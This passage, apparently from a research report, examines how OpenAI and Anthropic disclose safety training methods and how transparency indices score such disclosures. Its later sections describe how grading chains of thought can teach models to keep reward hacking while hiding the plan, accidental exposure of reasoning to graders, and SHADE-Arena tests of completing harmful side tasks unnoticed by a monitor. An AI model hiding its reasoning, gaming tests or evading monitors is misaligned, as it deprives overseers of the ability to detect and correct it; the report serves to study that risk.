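| Filtering hazardous material out of pretraining data | Vague: filtering, "including to reduce personal information" | Vague: "several data cleaning and filtering methods" |
| Training on written principles | Stated used: OpenAI taught the model "how to understand the Model Spec" | Stated as the aim: "the values described in Claude's constitution" |
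| Hiding the chain of thought from the reward function | Hedged: "fairly confident" of "no significant direct CoT grading pressures" | Stated used, with a lapse: an error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of RL episodes |
| Inoculation prompting | No statement found | Stated used: a "backup mitigation" |
| Scanning training runs | Stated used: monitoring of all tool-using traffic, "including evaluations and training runs" | Stated used: a section on monitoring behaviour during training |
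| Reading activations | Stated used to block harmful answers to users; under investigation as a way to catch misalignment | Stated used: a section on monitoring activations during RL |

The table does not include Google's Gemini 4 or Meta's Muse Wonder, and their absence is not evidence of which methods those companies use. A developer may also have described a method without using its usual name, so "No statement found" does not prove that the developer never disclosed it.

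None of the twelve entries is marked "stated not used", so a reader can use these documents to confirm that a developer used a method, but almost never to rule one out.

The first row is the most frustrating, because the results of *Deep Ignorance* make it worth knowing whether the largest developers filter out hazardous material. Anthropic's list of cleaning methods includes "classification", which could mean that a program removed texts on making pathogens or that it sorted web pages by language. OpenAI's example is personal information, which concerns privacy, not weapons.

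Both companies are much clearer about written principles, though Anthropic's sentence in the card gives a goal without explaining how the company used the document in training. Part of the history came out by accident, when a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its own character and values, as described in The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*. Amanda Askell, an ethicist at Anthropic, confirmed that the company had used the document in training and that his version was "pretty faithful". Disclosure of this method, at least, has since improved. By the time of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had published its constitution and named it in the section on training.

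Such a table is hard to fill in on a large scale because a card may describe a method without naming it. Neither the training section of the Astra card nor the paragraph on the Model Spec uses OpenAI's own term, deliberative alignment, so a reader has to judge whether the description matches that method.

The same phrase can also mean a training method in one card and a test score in another. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes "safe-completions" as a new approach to safety training that OpenAI used for all the GPT-5 models. This entry is close to ideal because it names the method and lists the models. The Astra card uses the phrase mainly as the name of a test score, the share of answers that stay within policy. A program that searched cards for the phrase would record the training method for both models, but for Astra it would mostly be picking up test results.

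Adding newer models probably wouldn't change the table much. If Mowshowitz is right that the training summary for Mythos 5.2 resembles those of its predecessors, the vague sentence on filtering has carried over. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, he quotes passages from the November card showing that OpenAI expanded its misalignment monitoring and strengthened containment for internal training, which fits the table's entry on scanning.

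Even a clear entry shows only whether a developer applied the method to a named model and, sometimes, at which stage. These are the second and third of the five questions about use. Only the entry on exposed reasoning gives a figure for the share of training, which is 8%.

### What developers volunteer

OpenAI and Anthropic nonetheless publish a good deal of unflattering information. Anthropic wrote the Mythos Preview card for a model it had decided not to release generally, and included problems it had found in its own safety processes. OpenAI listed the decline in Astra's monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions) among the main points of its overview. It also admitted it was still investigating why Astra had become much better at controlling the contents of its chain of thought.

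Some of the most valuable statements are about what developers did not do in training. After a July 2026 incident that involved the AI platform Hugging Face and exceptionally difficult hacking exercises, OpenAI built a test in which the model can cheat on such an exercise by attacking a system it was never asked to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Training Astra on the test could explain this difference, but OpenAI wrote that it had not built training environments to target the test or reproduce the incident, although its training does penalise cheating in other tasks. Two more tests, on whether a model respects warnings and refusals, were created after Astra had finished training.

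In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI volunteered that two of its prompt-injection tests used a portion of the training data, so high scores were no evidence that the model could resist new attacks. Without that disclosure, readers would have assumed they were. These statements reveal very little of what OpenAI keeps secret, but they greatly affect how one should read the results. A statement of the same length could settle several of the unclear entries in the table.

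Developers also disclose training practices outside their cards. In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it checks monitorability during training as well as before deployment. It also wrote that it believes frontier developers should train their models without live internet access, and that it had reorganised its research systems accordingly. It had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. A researcher who read only system cards would miss these disclosures, as well as what Anthropic wrote about inoculation prompting in the risk update.

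### What silence does to an estimate

Suppose ten models come out in a year, and a researcher wants to know what share used a certain safety method. The developers of four models report in the cards that they used it, the developer of one reports that it did not, and the other five cards don't mention the method.

The cards for five of the ten releases give no information on whether the method was used. If none of those five used it, the true figure is 4 out of 10, or 40%, and if all five did, it is 9 out of 10, or 90%. The cards are consistent with any figure in that range. A researcher who leaves out those five releases gets 4 out of 5, or 80%, which suggests much more precision than the cards support.

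In general, with *y* releases that answer yes, *n* that answer no and *s* that are silent,

*y* / (*y* + *n* + *s*) ≤ uptake ≤ (*y* + *s*) / (*y* + *n* + *s*).

The distance between the two limits is *s* / (*y* + *n* + *s*), the share of releases that are silent. The margin of error in an opinion poll shrinks as the pollster calls more people, but this distance depends only on that share. If half the cards are silent, the range is as wide for a hundred cards as for ten.

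The 80% figure would be right if the releases whose cards don't mention the method used it as often as the others. There is little reason to expect that, because the decision to mention a method probably depends on whether the company used it. If five of the ten releases used the method, four of those five developers reported using it, and only one of the other five reported not using it, then five cards would not mention it and the true uptake would be 50%. The cards would look the same if nine releases used the method but five of those nine developers kept it to themselves, perhaps as a trade secret, and the one that didn't use it said so. In that case, the true uptake would be 90%.

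The first explanation seems more likely for a method with a good reputation. Companies like to mention their precautions, and no entry in the table is marked "stated not used", which suggests that they rarely mention the ones they skipped. The second explanation is more plausible for a method that gives a competitive advantage or that attackers could exploit if they knew about it.

The same arithmetic applies to the actual table if we treat OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as the whole field, with one recent model each, and count Google and Meta as unknown. Anthropic stated that it used inoculation prompting, and nothing definite is available for the other three, so uptake is between 25% and 100%. Counting only Anthropic would give 100%. Two developers clearly stated that they trained on written principles, so the range for that method is 50% to 100%.

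The share of the field that filters out hazardous material could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because both of the available statements about data cleaning are vague. A lenient reader who assumed that "filtering" covers hazardous material would count both as yes and conclude that at least half the field filters out dangerous knowledge.

### Cards in bulk

*AI Transparency Atlas* examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, where developers share open models. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of the cards, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. The Foundation Model Transparency Index similarly scores companies on a fixed list of disclosures.

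The Atlas figures support the impression that documentation is weakest on safety. They don't apply directly to frontier developers, whose cards are far longer than those of a small team sharing a model online. The figures also measure only whether information is present, so OpenAI's "diverse datasets" would presumably count as information about training data, just as a complete list of sources would.

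A study of model cards from August 2026 found that the wording on safety depends on which company developed the model. The repeated paragraph in OpenAI's two cards is a small example. If a company reuses its phrasing from one model to the next, ten of its cards provide much less evidence than ten independent sources would. Reused wording could also remain in a card after the company had changed its training, so the cards might not show the change.

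### Statements that disappear

When a company drops a phrase from its cards, it is hard to know what to conclude. In the GPT-5.4 card from March 2026, OpenAI listed three sources of training data: the public internet, partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. It also said it used safety classifiers to "help prevent or reduce" harmful or sensitive content in the data, such as sexual material involving minors. The training section of the Astra card, released that September, omitted both the list and the sentence about classifiers.

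OpenAI very likely still screens its data for child abuse material, and somebody may just have shortened the section. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a format set by the European Union, is dated one day before the card. It covers the types and quantities of training data, so the company may have seen no need to describe the sources twice. Still, a researcher who coded the two cards by their training sections would record "stated used, scope unclear" for March and "vague" for September, and could easily report this as a decline in the use of data filtering.

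OpenAI gave no notice in the training section when it dropped the sentence on safety classifiers, but it handles the removal of tests much better. In the GPT-5.4 card, it announced that it would leave two monitorability tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory, out of future cards until it had improved them, because poor scores on the two seemed to come largely from mismatches between the monitor and the grader. In the Astra card, it retired two tests of biological design, reported their results one last time, and named their replacements.

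Cards also change after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September, once to correct health scores that were wrong because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic updated its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after release, and noted in the changelog that an earlier version had described the first form of its safeguards on AI development. Both companies logged these changes, but some edits are less visible. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI had softened a passage on AI self-improvement in the GPT-6.2 card on launch day, which he paraphrased as a change from "this is coming" to "this might someday happen". A study of cards therefore needs to keep a dated copy of each version it uses, so that others can check its coding later.

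### Releases without a card of their own

Some models are released without a card, and others get one late. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, saying that it was not a frontier model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. A late card is a nuisance for users who want to know the risks on the first day, but it matters much less for a yearly count of safety methods if it is published before the count.

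OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, but it does not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, which spends more computation on each answer and has no card of its own. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the card's statements about training apply to Pro. They apply if Pro is the same trained network run with more computation, in which case only the test results are missing, but they may not if OpenAI trained Pro further.

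Other releases share a document. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card as an appendix almost three weeks after the card was published, and a week later it added another appendix for "dots", a set of agents that run on Astra. Anthropic covers Fable and Mythos, which share their weights, in one card. Sharing a document is sensible, but anyone who measures uptake must then decide what counts as a release. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are two products from one training run, so counting them separately would give Anthropic's choices double weight in the total.

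When measuring how widely training methods are used, it makes more sense to count training runs. Even then, each model without a card adds a missing answer for every method. If an eleventh release with no card joined the ten in the example above, the possible range for uptake would widen from 40–90% to 36–91%, while the figure based only on developers that answered would stay at 80%.

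## What transparency indices measure

Each developer decides what goes into its system cards, so two cards can leave out different things and look equally thorough. Researchers who compile a transparency index avoid this problem by asking the same questions about every company and scoring the answers. The best-known example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team mainly from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT has published since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that companies build products on, such as the one behind a chatbot. The third and latest edition of the index came out in December 2025, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated it as current in October 2026.

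Companies scored an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Most of the score has little to do with safety methods. A company can earn points by disclosing its terms of use, its organisation chart or the amount of water it used for training.

### From a hundred questions to a score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) divides its 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, into three groups. Thirty-four cover what went into the model (such as data, computing power and training methods), 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles that use. Each "yes" is worth one point, so publishing the terms of use counts as much as disclosing every stage of training.

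The team asked 23 companies for a report on their flagship models. Seven agreed, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. To keep other important developers in the sample, the team used public documents to write reports for six more, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. It did not score the remaining ten. One of these said it was too busy. Another said this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies that focus on business customers, although the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

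For the six reports it wrote itself, the team also ran an AI agent built on Claude 4. On average, the agent found material the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed material they had found on 8. It did much worse on the questions about data, computing and training, where it found new material on at most one indicator per company and missed material on as many as eight. Wan and colleagues think this is because those questions require a close reading of a few documents rather than a quick look at many. Agents have improved a lot since then, but anyone surveying training methods by automated search should check for the same weakness.

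Two team members independently scored the 13 companies on every indicator and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. They would have agreed on many of these by chance, since most of the answers were "no". The initial scores averaged about 31 out of 100, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time. Correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.75, a little below the 0.80 for the nurses who read charts for McGlynn and colleagues. The scores therefore seem to be a fairly reliable measure of what companies wrote, but the scorers did not inspect anyone's training records.

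Each company then saw its draft scores and could reply. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated 18.9 answers and gained 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19. These gains are large relative to the final average of 40, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company put into the exercise. IBM, which scored 95, formatted almost every answer like the examples in the team's template.

### The few questions about safety methods

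A reader could learn much about the safety methods behind a model from only nine of the 100 indicators. Three concern how the developer processed its data, two concern the stages of training and the objective at each stage, and four concern measures the developer applied during post-training to reduce risk (post-training mitigations). The table below matches each of the last six with the closest of the five questions about use.

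| What a company had to disclose | Companies that did, out of 13 | Closest question about use |
|---|---|---|
| Its post-training mitigations | 8 | Has a developer used it in a named model? |
| Which risk each mitigation addresses | 5 | None |
| An evaluation of how well the mitigations work | 3 | With what effect? |
| Code and prompts for repeating that evaluation | 0 | With what effect? |
| All stages of training | About half | At which stage? |
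| The objective at each stage | About half | At which stage? |

None of the 100 indicators covers the share of training to which a developer applied a method.

The first row shows the share of companies that disclosed at least one post-training mitigation, which was 8 out of 13, or 62%. The share that used one may be higher. Meta, for example, earned no points on mitigations for Llama 4, but it very likely did some safety training on the model. Using the same limits as for system cards, the share of companies that used at least one mitigation is between 62% and 100%, and probably near the top. This share isn't very informative anyway, because "at least one mitigation" covers everything from a few hundred examples of polite refusals to a large programme of RL.

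The published percentages for mitigations include a fifth indicator, on how the developer prevents theft of the model's weights. This indicator is about security, not training. DeepSeek and Mistral both scored 20% on mitigations. Going by the lists of companies that earned each point, DeepSeek got its point for disclosing its mitigations and Mistral for describing how it protects its weights. A researcher who used the percentages to compare safety training would treat the two companies as equal.

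The indicators are also a poor match for the six safety methods. Filtering hazardous text out of pretraining data would come under data processing, where a developer could earn points for filtering of any kind. Two indicators cover whether the developer discloses how it wants its model to behave, but not whether it trained the model on a document describing that behavior. The only indicator about the chain of thought covers whether users can read it, not whether the reward function had access to it. Inoculation prompting, scanning of training runs and reading activations have no indicators of their own. A company could mention them in its list of mitigations, but it could earn the point for that list without doing so.

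### What Anthropic and OpenAI earned points for

Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 80% on mitigations, tied with IBM for the highest score. They listed their mitigations, linked them to risks, published some evidence that the mitigations worked, and described how they protect their model weights. They missed only the point for letting outsiders repeat the evaluation, which no company earned.

Neither company got more than three points on the 34 indicators about what went into the model. Anthropic's three were all for describing how it acquired data. Across the whole index, OpenAI got only two points that Anthropic did not, for its bug bounty and its policy on deleting data, so neither company got a point for its training stages, training objectives or data processing. A reader of the index would know that both companies applied mitigations and had some evidence that they worked, but not where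 the mitigations fitted into the training pipeline.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes the project's scored reports, which show how little a company may need to write to earn a point. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the point for data acquisition methods is based on a passage from the Claude 4 system card, where Anthropic wrote that it trained on "a proprietary mix of publicly available information on the Internet", along with data from third parties, contractors and consenting users, and data it had generated itself. It also described its web crawler. This is a fair answer to the question of how Anthropic gets its data, but it doesn't show whether the generated data made up 1% of the total or 60%.

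Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a zero for disclosing which of its products supply training data, with the answer listed as "Not disclosed." The report also includes a sample answer that companies received as a guide. That answer names two sources, a chatbot and a social media platform, without giving quantities, so OpenAI could apparently have earned the point with one sentence.

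The standard for mitigations seems similar. The indicator reads "Are the post-training mitigations implemented when developing the model disclosed?", and its name, "Mitigations taxonomy", suggests that categories are enough. If a company writes that it used "safety fine-tuning", readers would know that it used something of that description on a named model during post-training, but not which published method it was, if any, or how much of the training it covered. The separate indicator on efficacy is closer to the question about effects, but a company could satisfy it by testing all its mitigations together, which would leave the contribution of each unknown.

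The index has one clear advantage over system cards. Because someone has asked the company for the information, a refusal shows that the omission was not an oversight, though the method remains unknown. Anthropic declined to answer 27 of the 100 indicators, saying the information was proprietary. Amazon acknowledged that it does not disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google did so for 30, in some cases giving specific reasons, such as the risk that attackers could poison its training data.

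Direct questions can also lead companies to disclose what they don't do. In the 2024 edition, several companies clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data. System cards rarely include such statements. Companies that year published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

Something similar happened with the protection of model weights. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would secure their models. By the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, some for the first time because the team had asked. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't show how large the improvement was. But Anthropic and Google both answered this question after citing security as a reason for not answering others.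 This suggests that companies can sometimes describe a sensitive practice in general terms without revealing anything they want to protect.

The scores are also old for this field. The index covers the flagship models that companies chose as of May 2025, including Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and took the team a year to complete. It predates Anthropic's long risk reports of 2026.

### How much of the decline is real

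The score fell from 58 to 40 between two editions that used rather different indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators as the 2023 edition. The 2025 edition used 55 new indicators, adapted 36 from old ones and left only nine unchanged. It also made some indicators harder to satisfy. A company could once earn a point for a loose description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

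The number of companies that wrote their own reports fell from 14 to 7. Their share of the companies the team contacted fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25.

Part of that gap probably reflects real differences in openness. On six indicators that anyone could check from public material, such as whether the weights are open, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. But a company that writes its own report can also disclose facts that no outsider could have found. On 59% of the indicators about data, computing and training, only company-written reports earned a point.

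Changes in the sample also explain part of the drop. The team scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time in 2025, and these four averaged only 21.5 points. Based on the published figures, the average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025. That is a drop of about 6 points rather than 17, and some of it must still come from the new questions.

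Individual companies' scores changed a lot in both directions, which that smaller figure doesn't show. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while OpenAI fell from 49 to 35, Meta from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain some of its fall, but Meta and OpenAI wrote their own both times.

The best evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 Labs reported that it had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Neither company gave this information in 2025. Meta had disclosed the type and number of chips it used, but for Llama 4 it disclosed the type and total hours of use but not the number. Wan and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's GPT-4 system card described how reviewers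 and automated classifiers enforced its usage policies, while the o3 card gave much less detail.

For tracking safety methods, the most important decline in disclosure is in the indicators on training stages and objectives. Fewer companies earned these points than in earlier editions, and the indicators had stayed largely the same, so changed wording is a less likely explanation. Meta, among others, had previously disclosed this information and then stopped. Without a description of the training stages, outsiders may know that a company used a method but cannot tell at which stage it was used.

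### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes a scorecard on how responsibly companies develop AI, which covers both the quality of their practices and how much they disclose. The fourth edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June, and seven outside experts each graded the areas they knew best from A to F. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+.

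None of the 37 indicators covers which safety methods a developer used in training. One credits companies for publishing technical safety research, which is evidence that somebody tried a method but not that a product used it. Another covers whether a company publishes detailed documentation of how its models should behave. The closest indicator covers technical controls to detect and prevent misaligned behaviour, but it concerns models already running inside the company.

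The reasons for a grade are also harder to trace than the reasons for a point in the Stanford index. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator within an area, and the institute averages the experts' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. If a company disclosed that it had kept the chain of thought hidden from its reward function, a reader of the scorecard could not tell whether this had helped its grade, or by how much.

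The institute also sends companies a questionnaire to fill gaps in the public record. The 2026 version had 35 questions, including 16 about whistleblowing policies. Others covered outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams, but training methods had no heading of their own. Staff highlight the answers in the evidence they give the experts and publish the answers in full. Whether a company replies is one of the 37 indicators, so a company can lose marks for not replying.

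Five of the nine companies replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. The December 2025 edition also had five respondents (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), but they were not the same five. In 2026 xAI failed to reply for the first time since the first edition. Anthropic answered this questionnaire even though, the year before, it had left the writing of its transparency report to the Stanford team. A company may find it easier to send its whistleblowing policy than to answer a hundred questions, many about data and computing that it regards as trade secrets.

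The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. It also struggles to distinguish "poor transparency" from "poor strategy and implementation" because companies control what they disclose.

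## The case of training on chains of thought

Scorecards and system cards both depend on what a company writes about itself, and a company can be honestly mistaken. The best-documented example concerns one of the six safety methods, keeping the chain of thought hidden from the reward function. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI disclosed that their training had put pressure on the reasoning of several models, or had at least let graders read it. Most of these cases were accidents that the company missed at the time.

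### Why developers try to hide the reasoning

Suppose a model in RL can't get its code to pass the tests, so it writes in its reasoning that it will edit the tests instead, and then does so. If the reward function only checks whether the tests pass, the model learns to cheat, but staff can find the plan in its reasoning. Now suppose a second model grades the whole transcript, including the reasoning, and deducts points for the stated plan. The first model could raise its score by no longer cheating. It could also keep cheating without stating the plan, which works just as well if the grader can't detect the cheating from the code alone.

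Let *c* be the model's reasoning and *a* its actions and final answer. RL changes how the model writes *c* whether the reward is R(*a*) or R(*c*, *a*), because the reasoning is part of every episode it learns from. But only R(*c*, *a*) can give different scores to two episodes with the same *a*, so only under that reward can the model score higher by changing its reasoning alone.

OpenAI tested this on coding agents in early 2025. GPT-4o, acting as a monitor, was much better at detecting cheating when it could read an agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and output. But when OpenAI made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, heavy training produced agents that still cheated and no longer wrote about it in their reasoning.

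OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares reasoning that training does not penalize to private thought in humans. It also says that RL selects for reasoning that helps the model reach a high-scoring answer, so the text should contain much of what the model needed to work out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose authors included Google DeepMind and Anthropic staff, calls chain-of-thought monitoring promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommends that frontier developers consider how their decisions affect it.

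The damage from breaking the rule is probably limited. Redwood Research expects training on the chain of thought to mainly affect what a model writes when it doesn't need to, and to have less effect on its ability to solve hard problems without writing. If so, a model planning an elaborate sabotage would still have to write out its plan, but it might not need to write anything to notice that it was in a test or to have a goal it shouldn't have.

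### What companies said in 2025

OpenAI gave the clearest assurance, telling METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that it had put no direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning. This covers only direct pressure. A company could reward reasoning that cites its safety rules, never study whether this also teaches concealment, and still give the same assurance in good faith.

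Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, complained that autumn that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had said nothing on the subject. He found Anthropic's silence especially striking because the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very thorough and had a section on whether the model's reasoning was faithful. He took the omission as some evidence that Anthropic was training on chains of thought and didn't want to disclose it, though he thought an oversight or habitual secrecy was also quite likely.

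Anthropic soon clarified its position, which showed how hard it is to interpret silence. The company had put training pressure on the reasoning of earlier models but had moved away from this for Sonnet 4.5, the model whose card had made Greenblatt suspicious.

### Claude Opus 4

The facts about the earlier models became public because METR asked about them. In August 2025 METR began reviewing a draft of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces a checklist it sent Anthropic of assumptions it wanted to rely on. Two of these were that nobody had directly optimised the chain of thought to be legible or to win human approval, and that the model had received no negative reward for reasoning about scheming, deception or reward hacking.

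Anthropic replied that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report.

In the published version, Anthropic (2025) wrote that its training had applied "some optimization pressure" that probably discouraged Opus 4 and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. The company had no strict policy against such pressure. It also acknowledged internal miscommunications on the subject that "became clear only in response to questions from METR". It gave METR further details privately, so the public does not know how much pressure there was.

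The discovery weakened an argument by Anthropic that Opus 4 had not learned to hide its reward hacking. During training, the model's mentions of reward hacking in its reasoning had fallen at the same rate as the hacks Anthropic caught in its code. Anthropic thought the mentions would have fallen faster if the model had been learning to hide its hacks. METR replied that it isn't obvious what relative rates to expect from such a model, and that the training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning was a reason to take the possibility of hidden hacking more seriously. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities.

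### The errors of 2026

On 5 December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued to refrain from training on the model's chain of thought.

Two technical errors then affected Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. According to Redwood Research, one exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training, and Anthropic reported it in the model's system card. The other was far larger, and Anthropic disclosed it only in April, in its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone who read the February card would reasonably have concluded that the exposure was tiny, as Anthropic itself apparently did.

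The larger error accounts for the 8% figure for Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced it to three groups of environments: computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of STEM problems. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The risk update gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview, although Redwood later applied it to all three models.

Anthropic listed one further exception to its practice. Some of the supervised fine-tuning data came from transcripts of earlier models, and the filters that selected those transcripts had access to the reasoning. This puts less pressure on the reasoning than a reward would, but it still affects the reasoning a model learns to imitate.

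Readers of Redwood's post on the errors added two later disclosures in the comments. The exposure reached 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7, probably because much of its training was over before anyone found the error. It was much smaller for Opus 4.8, whose system card Anthropic published on 28 May 2026.

| Claude model | What Anthropic disclosed about pressure on the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 | Some pressure, amount unpublished |
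| Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | A move away from the earlier practice |
| Opus 4.5 | Continued to refrain |
| Opus 4.6 | One error in under 0.01% of episodes, and a larger one, share not given |
| Sonnet 4.6 | The larger error, share not given |
| Mythos Preview | The larger error, about 8% of episodes |
| Opus 4.7 | 7.8% of episodes |
| Opus 4.8 | A much smaller share |

Nobody knows how much harm this did. Anthropic considers it plausible that the error affected Mythos Preview's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing. In SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful one, the model has to finish both without a monitor noticing. Earlier Claude models succeeded about 0% of the time when they wrote long chains of thought, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Either the error or greater general ability could explain the rise. The later models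 provide some reassurance, since exposure fell sharply from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 without a significant change in success on the same test. But the two models presumably differ in other ways too.

### Could the exposed reasoning have changed any rewards?

One commenter on Redwood's post argued that Anthropic had been sloppy but had not trained on the chain of thought. In office work or computer use, the reward depends on whether the model finished the task. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total gives the same score whatever the model was thinking, so R(*c*, *a*) equals R(*a*) even if the program receives the reasoning as input.

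Others replied that reward models often grade against a rubric that includes general standards of conduct, which a stated intention to misbehave would violate. Even a grader instructed to assess only task completion might give a lower score to a model whose output stated that it was going to cheat.

Anthropic's description supports the reply, at least for some episodes. Anthropic wrote that the reward code with access to the reasoning included preference models (trained to judge which answers people would prefer) "in some cases", and that this would have applied some supervision to the chains of thought. It didn't break down the 8% by type of grader, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on the share of episodes in which the reasoning could have changed the score. The true share might be far lower.

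Anthropic could narrow this down with a test that Redwood Research suggested for finding such errors. It would change only the reasoning in a finished episode, rerun the reward function and check whether the score changes. Only the developer can run this test, because it requires the episodes and the reward functions.

### OpenAI's scan of its own training

When Redwood criticised Anthropic over these errors in April 2026, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought free of such pressure. OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intention to misbehave, and Redwood had heard that some OpenAI staff were working hard to keep it that way. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March, it repeated its commitment not to optimise chains of thought directly, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

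In May OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. It had built a system that automatically detects when a grader can see the reasoning, and used it to scan past training runs. The scan found that language models grading episodes had access to the chain of thought (CoT) in part of the RL for several recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* names two of the affected models, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of episodes.

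OpenAI then looked for signs of harm. It found that graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts agreed with each other. It also tracked a monitorability score, which comes from an earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, and combines results from a suite of tests. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found no effect on the score.

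OpenAI also trained models under deliberate pressure on the chain of thought to find out how much it takes to change the reasoning. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any released model was trained on, and the amounts tried did not change the properties that OpenAI measured. OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have done substantial damage.

### Redwood's review

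OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft before publication and changed it in response to the most important criticisms. Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis. It judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that learning of the error would otherwise have added about the risk of deploying the affected models. That number is one reviewer's judgement, but the reasons for the remaining 20% are specific.

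Comparing graders can't detect small effects. Two blind graders with different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, and access to the reasoning could then change 1% of the scores undetected. The monitorability score might also miss a narrow change. Redwood imagined a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes and gets a lower reward only in those. Over a long training run, it might learn to stop mentioning them while its other reasoning stayed the same, which would leave its monitorability score unchanged.

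Such episodes would be extremely rare. With the faulty grader in 1.5% of episodes, they would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of the total, or about one in 67,000. (Redwood's review gives the product as 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high.) But frontier RL runs are so large that even a tiny fraction may be a lot of training. In a separate estimate, Redwood supposed that the run had ten trillion tokens and that the reasoning changed the faulty grader's score 1% of the time. That gives 1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion, or 1.5 billion affected tokens. At one in 67,000, the same run would have about 150 million.

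Redwood called the size of the RL run the most important fact missing from OpenAI's post. It suspects that even the affected part of the run used more RL than almost all research on how quickly training on chains of thought damages monitorability. OpenAI's staff know the number, but the company treats it as commercially sensitive. Confidentiality therefore prevented outsiders from checking the effect of the error even after OpenAI had disclosed the error.

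OpenAI's experiments with deliberate pressure partly fill this gap. Redwood found them compelling for the properties they covered, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. It was less sure that they apply to rare admissions of bad motives, which might respond to training at a different speed. It estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the accident had taught the models to suppress such admissions. Even if it had, Redwood thought the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging, and the main loss would be early evidence that a model was misaligned.

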